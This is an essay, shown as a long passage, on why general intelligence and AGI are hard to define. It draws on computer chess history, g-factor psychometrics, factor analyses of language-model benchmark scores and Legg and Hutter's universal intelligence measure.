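# Why general intelligence is hard to define, and how skill at chess differs from perception and movement

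## The question and the terms it uses

General intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has it. People have asked for decades when such a machine will arrive, but they have never agreed on how wide the range must be or how well the machine must perform. When two people give different dates, it is often unclear whether they disagree about technology or only about the definition of AGI.

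The history of computer chess illustrates why general intelligence is hard to define. In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Educated people had long regarded chess as one of the highest forms of human thought. Yet in 1997 no machine could go into an unfamiliar dining room and clear the table, which an eight-year-old can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already generalized from this pattern, arguing that what people find hard is easy for machines and vice versa. This claim is now called Moravec's paradox.

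### Why researchers chose chess

In *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon gave practical reasons for working on chess. He thought the problem unimportant in itself but wanted to develop techniques that would later serve for jobs such as routing telephone calls or translating between languages. Chess suited this purpose because the rules define the allowed moves, checkmate sets the goal, and the problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. One can also test the machine against a person. *Computer Chess*, a later article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, proposed the game as a yardstick for the whole field because chess players already had numerical ratings.

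Other researchers hoped chess would be more than a convenient exercise. Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Newell and Simon also expected a computer champion by 1968, according to the reading list in the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*.) They reasoned roughly that playing chess well takes general intelligence, so a machine that plays chess well has general intelligence. The premise is close to true of people, since nearly everyone who plays good chess can also recognise a face, follow a conversation and carry a tray. But this reflects how people come to play chess well, and Deep Blue did it differently, by searching through enormous numbers of possible continuations. Shannon had predicted that a chess machine would force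 people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking, in a passage quoted by the historian Nathan Ensmenger in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011).

AI researchers also call chess the fruit fly, or *Drosophila*, of their field. Many readers know the comparison from John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, but McCarthy (1989), in *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, credited it to Alexander Kronrod, a Russian mathematician who had to defend using scarce computer time for a chess match in the 1960s. Geneticists chose flies for convenience rather than importance: a generation takes two weeks, thousands fit in a bottle and they cost little to feed. McCarthy thought that chess had failed to play this part because the people who wrote the programs were mostly sportsmen or businessmen with little interest in publishing how they worked. He was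 harsher after the Deep Blue match. In a review available on the website of SWI-Prolog, a programming language, he compared computer chess to a genetics whose practitioners had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies for racing. Ensmenger puts more of the blame on brute search. Programs that relied on it improved with every faster computer, and this steady success drew researchers away from approaches that might have taught them more. Both explanations can be true, and under either one a machine could reach the top of chess without anybody learning much about intelligence in general.

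### The working vocabulary

Deep Blue was a narrow system because its makers built it for one task. The term also covers systems for a small family of tasks. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a medical program that was good at diagnosing bacterial infections but contained no information about what a bacterium, a doctor or a hospital is. Nobody could even ask it what to do for today's patient, given that yesterday's patient with the same symptoms had died. IBM also counts the models behind self-driving cars as narrow in its account of AGI, so a narrow system's task need not be as abstract as chess. "Small family" is a loose phrase. A program that plays chess, Go and draughts is surely still narrow, but nobody has specified how many more tasks would change that.

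Strategic skill is skill at choosing moves towards a goal by looking ahead. Everyday skill is skill at perception and movement that almost everyone has, such as recognising objects, walking and handling things. Most activities need both. Someone clearing a table has to plan a little, for example by removing the glasses before the tablecloth, and a chess player has to see the pieces and pick them up. Shannon's design for a chess machine required neither seeing nor handling pieces, because the machine would receive the position as 64 numbers, one for each square, and type out its move.

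Chess also differs from clearing a table in being a closed task, with fixed, fully stated rules and a clear test of success. Susan Epstein, a computer scientist at Hunter College, notes that playing a game to win is a well-defined problem once the rules are unambiguous. In an open task, the relevant facts, the permitted actions or the test of success are not all specified in advance. Someone clearing a table may have to decide whether a guest has finished with a half-full glass, or whether an old bowl can go in the dishwasher. Whether a task is open or closed is independent of whether it relies on looking ahead or on perception and movement, though the two distinctions are easy to confuse. Sorting a fixed set of photographs into cats and dogs is a closed task that relies on perception, while negotiating a treaty is a very open task that requires a lot of looking ahead. The contrast between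 Deep Blue's success at chess and machines' difficulty clearing a table therefore doesn't by itself show whether machines were bad at everyday skills or bad at open tasks.

Shannon expected a programmer, advised by chess masters, to write in the value of each piece and the other features of a good position. Most present systems learn instead. In supervised learning, or learning from examples, the system receives many inputs with the right answers, compares its own answers with them, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the difference. A program could learn chess this way from recorded games, by predicting the move the master made in each position. In reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, the system acts without being given right answers, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. A chess program might play many games against itself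 and get a point for each win.

A language model is a system that learns to predict text, and now often images and actions, and that people can use for many tasks. Developers first train it on examples, where the right answer is the next word of an existing text, and commonly add training by trial and reward afterwards. The same model may translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a chess opening. Deep Blue is clearly a narrow system, but it is much harder to say whether a language model is narrow or general.

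Researchers usually compare AI systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score doesn't establish what else a system can do, and the same was true earlier of skill at chess.

### Where the word AGI came from

The first AI researchers had little need for a special term for general intelligence in machines, since for many of them that was the aim of AI. According to IBM, progress towards humanlike intelligence was elusive over the following decades, while programs for specific tasks did much better. Researchers who still wanted to build general intelligence then needed a name for it.

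In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel describes choosing the term around 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad capabilities, at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but found nothing better. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI", but its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for a chess computer as strong as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in a debate about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. The new term also recalled the g factor, the single statistical factor psychologists use to summarise the positive correlations between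 people's scores on different mental tests.

Some years after he began using the term "artificial general intelligence", Goertzel learned that Gubrud (1997) had already used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud worried that fully automated military production would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. By the term he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A computer could meet any one of these conditions and fail the others, because complexity and speed are properties of the machinery, reasoning is a cognitive ability, and usefulness in a factory or an army also depends on the factory or the army.

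Goertzel accepts the term despite its faults. He grants that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problems than others, and that nobody has a completely clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics. Legg and a co-author collected more than 70 definitions of it. Goertzel does insist on distinguishing how general an intelligence is from its degree. Deep Blue had a high degree of intelligence at chess, the one thing it could do, but almost no generality.

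### What a well-defined target needs

A forecast needs a clear target, so that people can agree afterwards whether somebody has hit it. Whoever sets the target must decide which systems count, how to measure their performance, and what score is enough. Chess came about as close as any task in AI to having a clear target, but even in chess each of these choices makes a difference.

One difficulty is deciding which systems count. In 1770 the engineer Wolfgang von Kempelen built a chess-playing automaton that toured Europe for decades and, as Ensmenger recounts, defeated Napoleon, but a man hidden inside it was playing the games. Judged by results alone, a machine was playing strong chess in the eighteenth century, and only a rule about what counts as a machine excludes it. The same problem arises today with a robot that calls a remote operator whenever it gets stuck, or a system that routes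 each task to one of several narrow programs.

A measure of chess skill has to include the time allowed for each move, because that time can determine which player is better. Shannon pointed out that the designer of a chess program could in one sense always outplay it by applying its method at greater depth, but he would need several weeks for a move that took the machine a few minutes.

The date when computers became good at chess depends on the threshold chosen. McCarthy said in 1989 that the best program had just beaten its first grandmaster, but the world champion did not lose a match to a computer until 1997. Two forecasters who chose these different thresholds would have been right about dates some eight years apart, while agreeing about everything that happened in between.

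Most proposed tests for AGI have worse problems. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes one of the more concrete ones, the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine passes if it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The test has the merit of using an open-ended task that requires everyday skill. It doesn't specify a number of homes, a time limit or an acceptable rate of broken cups, but these would be easy to add. A more serious problem is that a robot could pass by making coffee in any kitchen while being able to do nothing else, which would make it as narrow as Deep Blue. In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines with a broader range of abilities: reading Shakespeare, greasing a car, playing office politics, telling a joke and having a fight. A machine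 might manage some of these without being able to make coffee, and neither proposal gives a way to decide which failure matters more.

### Three ways in which a target can be ill-defined

The mildest defect is a vague boundary, where everybody can measure the same quantity and people disagree only about where to draw the line. Ratings put chess players in order, for example, but people differ over the rating at which "strong" begins. This kind of vagueness does little harm to forecasts. Let T(c) be the first date on which some system reaches score c. If d is a higher score than c, then T(d) cannot be earlier than T(c), because a system that reaches d has also reached c. Two forecasters who draw different lines will give different dates, but each can read the other's forecast as a claim about another point on the same curve.

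The problem is worse when one name covers several quantities, as in Gubrud's definition. Suppose system A scores 95 out of 100 for chess and 5 for clearing tables, while system B scores 50 and 45. To say which is more generally competent, testers must decide how much each task counts in a combined score. With equal weights, A gets 50 and B gets 47.5. If chess counts for 40 per cent and tables for 60, A gets 41 and B gets 47, so the order reverses even though every measurement is correct. Defining the threshold for general intelligence more precisely does not help, since people who weight the tasks differently disagree about which system is closer to it. They have to choose one weighting and defend it, or give up the single score and forecast each quantity separately.

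There may also be no such quantity as general intelligence. Eighteenth-century chemists asked how much phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, a metal contained. Their scales were fine and they often weighed carefully, but the question had no answer because phlogiston does not exist. A sceptic can similarly argue that people and machines have particular skills, some of which help with others, but no general intelligence that a system can have more or less of. If so, a tester can still average the scores on any list of tasks, but the average describes only performance on that list. Someone who draws up a different list with equal care has not measured the same thing better or worse.

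One can often tell which defect is at work by imagining that two people in a dispute know everything a pair of systems can do. If they agree on which system is more general and disagree only about whether it is general enough, the boundary is vague. If they rank the systems differently, and each can name a measure that would matter even to someone who had never heard of AGI, they are talking about different quantities. If they can offer only rival lists of tasks, based on nothing more than a feeling that intelligence is for such tasks, the sceptic starts to look right.

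Which of these problems makes AGI hard to define depends first on whether general intelligence is a single thing. Much of the evidence on this comes from humans, and people who are good at one kind of mental task do tend to be good at others. Whether machines must show the same pattern is a separate question.

The answer also depends on whether strategic skill and everyday skill differ in kind. If they do, success at one is weak evidence about the other, and a combined score will hide more than it shows. If engineers simply solved the closed tasks first, chess and everyday skill may be earlier and later stages of the same progress.

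The last question is how the difficulty of defining general intelligence affects forecasts of AGI. If the term has a vague boundary, the date of AGI is a range. If it refers to several quantities, AGI has several dates. If it refers to no quantity, AGI has no date, even if someone could predict exactly when a robot will clear the table.

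## Whether intelligence is one thing

### The argument from disagreement

One reason to doubt that general intelligence is a single thing is that experts have never agreed on what it is. In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman edited *What Is Intelligence?*, in which experts set out their own definitions, and one chapter compared these with the answers from a similar symposium in 1921. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, brought together the seventy-odd definitions mentioned earlier, and people are still adding to them. The argument runs as follows:

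1. Experts have studied intelligence for over a century and still define it differently.
2. If the word named a single thing, people who had studied it for that long would agree on what it is.
3. So the word does not name a single thing.

The disagreement is real, but smaller than the number of definitions suggests. *Toward the Axiomatization of Intelligence* (2025) treats the many definitions as evidence that the question is still open, and gives five examples. One is Erwin Schrödinger's remark that an organism feeds on negative entropy, which is about staying alive. Other definitions differ mostly in wording. David Wechsler, who designed a well-known family of intelligence tests, described intelligence as a capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment, which is much the same as reaching goals in varied surroundings, as other writers put it.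 But some definitions differ in substance. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples of the same concept. Ng accepts that this definition covers a species producing offspring and a company that keeps turning out products under one brand, though Wechsler's probably would not.

The argument fails at its second premise, because people can measure a thing before they understand it. By the 1720s Daniel Fahrenheit was making mercury thermometers whose readings matched one another, while scholars still disputed whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion. The modern account, based on moving molecules, came more than a century later. Someone in 1750 could have collected definitions of heat and concluded, by the same argument, that thermometers measured no single thing.

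People still had good reason to trust thermometers. Those filled with mercury, alcohol or air ranked objects by warmth in nearly the same order, and that order predicted which way heat would flow when two of the objects touched. But the everyday notion of heat covered more than one quantity. Later in the eighteenth century, Joseph Black distinguished temperature from the amount of heat. A lukewarm bath, for example, can hold more heat than a boiling kettle, even though its temperature is lower.

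None of this shows that intelligence is a single quantity like temperature. Whether different measurements agree is much better evidence than whether experts agree on a definition, which is poor evidence either way. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston, which doesn't exist, agreed with each other fairly well.

### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie offered another explanation for disagreements that never end. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), Gallie called certain concepts in politics, art and morality "essentially contested concepts". Competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply the words for these concepts because the words both describe and praise. For example, two critics can agree about every brushstroke in a painting and still disagree about whether it is art.

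Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's marks in "intelligence". Calling something intelligent is praise, the word covers many things at once, new cases can change its meaning, and people who disagree about its meaning know that they disagree. When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in the language model GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted. Gallie also required that the rival parties all accept some shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether "intelligence" meets that condition. On this view, even a partial fit is enough to predict that more evidence about what systems can do will not end the argument.

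That prediction seems right about the word, but it doesn't rule out measurement. "Healthy" is a word of praise too, and people can argue for a long time about whether an injured marathon runner is healthy, yet blood pressure can be measured and predicts strokes. If "intelligence" is contested in Gallie's sense, no test will settle who deserves to be called intelligent, but much of the word's use could still refer to a measurable quantity.

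The psychologist Alison Gopnik has a more direct reason for doubt. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, which also makes them poor long-term planners. Unlike the argument from disagreement, this one has an implication psychologists can check. If such trade-offs were the rule among adults too, people who did well on one kind of mental test should tend to do badly on another.

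### Spearman's finding

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and proposed that a single underlying variable, g, explained this. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise in perfect step, 0 when they have no linear relationship and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reviews research that puts the average correlation between a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold, and have found it in many human cultures and in dogs, orangutans and deer.

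A small example shows how a single factor comes out of such correlations. Suppose many people take three tests, in vocabulary, arithmetic and mentally rotating shapes, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If the scores are scaled so that each test has a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. The single factor is the weighted sum of the three scores with the largest possible variance, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Since the tests are interchangeable, the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The unweighted sum of the scores has a variance of 6, made up of three variances of 1 and six covariances of 0.5, because each pair counts twice. The weights divide this by 3, leaving 2. One number per person therefore captures 2 of the 3 units of variance, or 67 per cent.

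Statisticians call this number the first principal component, and many writers loosely call it the first factor. With p tests that all correlate at r, its share of the variance is (1 + (p − 1)r)/p. Three unrelated tests would still give 33 per cent, and twelve tests correlating at 0.5 would give only 54. Factor analysis proper is stricter and counts only the variance the tests share. In the example, each score would be 0.71 times g plus something specific to that test, because 0.71 × 0.71 gives the required correlation of 0.5, and g would then account for 50 per cent of the variance. Both 67 and 50 per cent correctly describe the same data, so percentages from different studies are comparable only if the methods match.

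In real test batteries, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a level of group factors below g, such as verbal ability, spatial ability, memory and speed, with more specific abilities below those. One proposed score for AGI uses a similar catalogue of human abilities. There is quite good evidence that g is not just a product of one particular set of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which researchers extracted g from independently constructed batteries and found that the results correlated above 0.95. The factor also predicts outcomes including school results, job performance and health.

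One skeptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan, argues in Scientific American that intelligence tests reflect a culture's current values and conditions. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, and this doesn't make them more intelligent. This is a strong argument against comparing scores across centuries, but a weaker one against the correlations between test scores among people of the same time and place. It still bears on which tests are included, because a society that valued farming skills would presumably test for other things, and those scores might not correlate as well.

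### The same correlations without a common cause

Spearman explained the correlations by a common cause, something in a person that helps with every test. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require a common cause.

Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small abilities, which Thomson called bonds, and that they vary independently from person to person. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is the sum of those 500. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities, because each ability used in one test has an even chance of being used in the other. If every ability has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 500 and any two scores have a covariance of 250, so their correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. Three such tests give a first component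 with 67 per cent of the variance, as before, although nothing in this mind acts on all the abilities.

The correlations between tests don't require an ability common to all of them, because each pair of tests overlaps but different pairs share different abilities. With three tests, about 125 abilities happen to be in all of them, and a sceptic might object that these are just g under another name. But with ten tests the expected number is about one, and with twenty it is practically zero, while the correlations stay at 0.5.

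In Thomson's model, if one test draws on a share p of the abilities and another on a share q, their correlation is √p × √q. In Spearman's model, each correlation is also a product of two numbers, one for each test, measuring how strongly the test depends on g. Any set of correlations that fits one model will therefore fit the other. *Measuring mental capacity*, a paper on how to fit Thomson's model to data, calls the two "statistically indistinguishable", even though they imply very different accounts of the brain.

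Other evidence might still distinguish Spearman's model from Thomson's. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a set of notes on the problem, tentatively suggests looking at the pattern of people's expected scores, with random error removed. If g were all that mattered, these would lie along a line, so a person's expected score on one test would determine their expected scores on all the others. If many independent abilities mattered, the scores could lie anywhere. But Spearman also allowed each test its own specific ability, and if those abilities are stable, people will be off the line under his model as well.

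Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects on different grounds that Thomson's model restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and adds that Thomson disavowed it as a description of how the mind physically works. The objection has some merit. In the example with 1,000 abilities, the sum of all of them correlates with every test at 0.71, exactly as g did, so Thomson's model does contain a quantity that behaves like g. But that quantity is a total, just as a family's wealth is the total of its house, savings and car. Wealth can predict much about the family's future without being a separate possession that causes the others.

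Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that explains the regularity. Spearman's "mental energy" was a proposal about psychological g, as are later proposals that identify g with processing speed or a particular brain network. The correlations between test scores establish only psychometric g. They would look the same whether people differed in one thing that helps on every test or in many things that each help on many tests.

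Two other explanations also involve no common cause. In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes arithmetic problems easier to follow. Process overlap theory resembles Thomson's model but emphasizes processes such as holding attention, which many tests require along with more specific ones. In all these theories, g is a good summary of how people differ but not a single thing inside them.

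### Why machines need not follow the human pattern

Correlations between abilities depend on the population measured, so whether machines have a g factor depends on which machines are included. People are an unusual population because their brains develop in broadly similar ways, and much of what makes them differ, such as illness, nutrition or schooling, affects many abilities at once. Engineers, by contrast, can build a machine with one ability and none of the others. Suppose two chess computers score 90 and 100 at chess and 0 at recognising objects, and two vision programs have the reverse scores. Across these four machines, the two skills correlate at −0.99. Including some systems that do both well and some that do both badly could make the correlation positive.

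The dimensions along which people differ may also be the wrong ones for machines. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reviews work in which researchers gave language models questionnaires designed for people, and reports that the answers did not show the structure expected in people. Those questionnaires cover personality and values rather than ability, so the result only suggests that tests of ability might have the same problem.

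Even when a general factor appears among machines, it does not necessarily mean that any of them has general intelligence. If a few hundred pocket calculators were tested on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the faulty ones made mistakes in all three, the scores would correlate strongly and one factor would account for nearly all the variation, yet every calculator can do only arithmetic. Conversely, a hundred identical copies of a machine that could do any job would show no general factor, because a factor describes differences in scores and the copies would all score the same.

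Some psychologists want to define AGI by such correlations. Ilić and Gignac describe a proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai to treat AGI as the positive manifold itself, which can exist at any level of performance, rather than as human-level performance. This would make AGI measurable, but it would also count the calculators as AGI unless it required a wide range of tests, and the original disagreement was about how wide that range must be. Ilić and Gignac do require a wide range, since they expect true AGI to show up on spatial as well as verbal tests, so they call what they found in language models "artificial general ability".

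### Factor studies of language models

For the version of their study published in 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded test scores for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many models were close copies of each other, so the researchers removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, which left 591. They used twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, the average was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. These figures are higher than in people.

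Some of the difference comes from the tests. Random error weakens correlations, and long tests have less of it. The median test here had 300 questions, and a language model doesn't get tired. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also similar. The three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, and no test measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But similarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because verbal tests correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Ilić and Gignac had planned to use a statistical model with four separate abilities under the general factor, but it failed by producing impossible negative variances. They found the model they report by exploring the same data. They also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill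 and knowledge acquired in training.

Krakauer examines how the factor has changed over time. His data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores are missing because old models were never run on the new tests and developers stopped reporting results on the old ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in these scores.

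He then divides the models into four periods and repeats the analysis on four of the tests, leaving out science. The first component's share rises from 79 per cent to 92, then falls to 80 and then 64. Krakauer's explanation is that all skills rose together in 2023 and early 2024 because every company was building bigger versions of much the same thing, and that developers later began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning, code and tool use.

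The last figure is too weak to support much. The four periods contain 3, 8, 7 and 4 models. With four models the first component must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and with three it must account for at least half. Krakauer treats the last period as descriptive only, because his significance test cannot run on so few models, and he did not confirm a second factor in any analysis where the test could run. The share could also fall because recent models get nearly full marks on the older tests. The remaining differences are then largely accidental, which lowers the correlations even if no model has specialised. His comparison on all five tests is better evidence. It shows the share falling from 92 to 77 per cent between the second period and the third, though with only seven models in each.

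Krakauer also looks for trade-offs hidden by the general factor. After he removes the first component from the five tests, the ten remaining correlations average −0.24, and seven of them are negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, which would fit Gopnik's view. But the average would be about this low even without such trade-offs. The five tests have almost equal weight in the component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The two pairs that stay clearly positive, competition mathematics with graduate science and school arithmetic with programming, are more informative. They may be the beginnings of group factors like those found in humans.

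### What progress, size and shared data do to the correlations

Among children aged five to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Release date has the same effect on correlations between language models' skills, because later models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 per cent of the variance in school arithmetic and 72 per cent in graduate science. If these two skills had nothing else in common, their correlation would still be the square root of 0.47 × 0.72, or about 0.58.

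Krakauer corrects for this by subtracting from each score what the release date alone would predict. The first component's share then falls from 90 to 77 per cent, but all ten correlations remain positive. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, makes a similar correction with newer models, using data from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Across the 96 model versions with scores on all twelve tests, the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance that the tests share before the correction and 59.6 per cent after it. This change is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

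Zhu also points out that the correction removes some real improvement, because later models have better data and training methods. The corrected figures measure only whether a model that is better at mathematics than others of the same age also tends to be better at programming. It does, though the tendency is weaker than in the raw figures.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) instead corrects for a model's size, measured by its number of adjustable values. This lowers the average correlation on 19 reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size, which has no counterpart among people. In his preferred analysis, that factor, which had 72 per cent of the shared variance, is replaced by two factors with 41 and 36 per cent. But the same split appears when he rescales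 the scores and leaves size out, so the rescaling may cause it. Even if the factor is a stand-in for size, it could still be real. If making a model bigger improves it at almost everything, size is closer to Spearman's common cause than anything researchers have established in people.

Companies train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet. The overlap can explain why a model that scores higher on one test tends to score higher on many others. The text contains law, arithmetic and programming, so a model that absorbs more of it will improve in all of them. This closely resembles Thomson's theory, with thousands of small patterns in the text in place of the bonds. The text may also include the tests' questions and answers, which would raise several scores at once for any model that has seen them. Many models are also modified versions of the same original, so 591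 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would.

Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu mentions one earlier study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reports three in an analysis of 858 test questions, but the researchers had fixed the number beforehand because three gave a stable result that was easy to interpret. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It presents this both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The second interpretation weakens the first, because ten versions of one test would produce a strong factor in almost any population.

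Zhu's other test, which doesn't require counting factors, measures how well a model's score on one benchmark can be predicted from its scores on all the others. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent. The gain was statistically clear with the methods that predicted best, but it reversed with another family of methods. For the language models on that leaderboard, then, a single number predicts these scores nearly as well as three factors, though the test doesn't show why.

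But the tests in these studies consist almost entirely of written questions, programming and work on a computer. Zhu excluded the one benchmark with images from the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. None of the studies tested movement, so they provide no evidence about whether a machine that is better at mathematics would also be better at clearing a table.

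## Intelligence as success across all possible tasks

Any list of tests leaves something out, as the tests of language models left out movement. A definition could avoid choosing a list by counting success at every possible task. Legg and Hutter (2007) turned that idea into a formula in *Universal Intelligence*. They began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave each part an exact mathematical meaning.

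### Universal intelligence, term by term

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. As in reinforcement learning, the agent has to work out the goal from the rewards. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing one earns an average of 0.5 per round, compared with 0.25 for always guessing two.

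The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with one term in the sum for every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. Nobody could use a computer to test an agent in any other kind of environment, and Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that the physical world is of another kind.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in the environment. Comparing totals normally requires choosing how long to count. An agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round will have about 90 after 100 rounds, while one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 a round will have only 36. After 1,000 rounds the explorer is ahead, by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by including only environments where the total reward is at most 1, however long they run. The coin game would qualify if its prize started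 at a half and halved every round. The balance between early and late rewards then depends on the environment, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

The other factor, 2^(−K(μ)), is the environment's weight. Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, because equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

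K(μ) measures how complex an environment is by the length, in bits, of the shortest program for it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program, whereas the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the results themselves. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. A simulated city would need a long program, but if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did, even an agent that did nothing would succeed.

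By this measure Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has earned the best rewards after each observation, because that learner can pick up simple regularities in many environments. They point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. They don't know how a person would score. Much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses, so they think some learning programs might score nearly as well as people.

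### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can calculate K for every input. Suppose one could, and that it was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, could use it to go through all possible strings in order and print the first one whose K is over a million. But since an 11,000-bit program would then produce that string, its K would be at most 11,000, which is a contradiction. People can still find upper limits for K, since the length of any program that produces a string is one, but they have no general way of knowing whether a shorter program exists.

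Legg and Hutter treat this as a difficulty for tests of intelligence rather than for the definition. They compare it with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a list of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with a clear pattern that passed them all. It is better to define randomness as the absence of any pattern and accept that tests can only look for some patterns. Similarly, a tester could estimate universal intelligence by generating programs at random, running the agent in each resulting environment and weighting the scores by program length. This seems a good defence, especially now that developers can train a system on the kinds of question that a benchmark contains.

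### The choice hidden in the weights

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Chess might take a single built-in command in one language and thousands of lines in another. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K relative to a reference machine. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing machines can lengthen the shortest programs by no more than the length of the translator. They expected the translator to be short for reasonable machines.

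But a small difference in length changes the weights enormously. A translator of 100 bits, about the size of a dozen typed characters, can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or roughly 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent ones.

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect could be. Leike and Hutter start with any fixed pattern of behaviour that a program can produce, such as always pressing the left button. They then describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but permanently stops giving reward, a state they call "hell", once the agent does anything else. Some reference machine has a very short program for this environment, so the environment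 gets nearly all the weight. On that machine, an agent that can only press left scores almost as high as any agent can.

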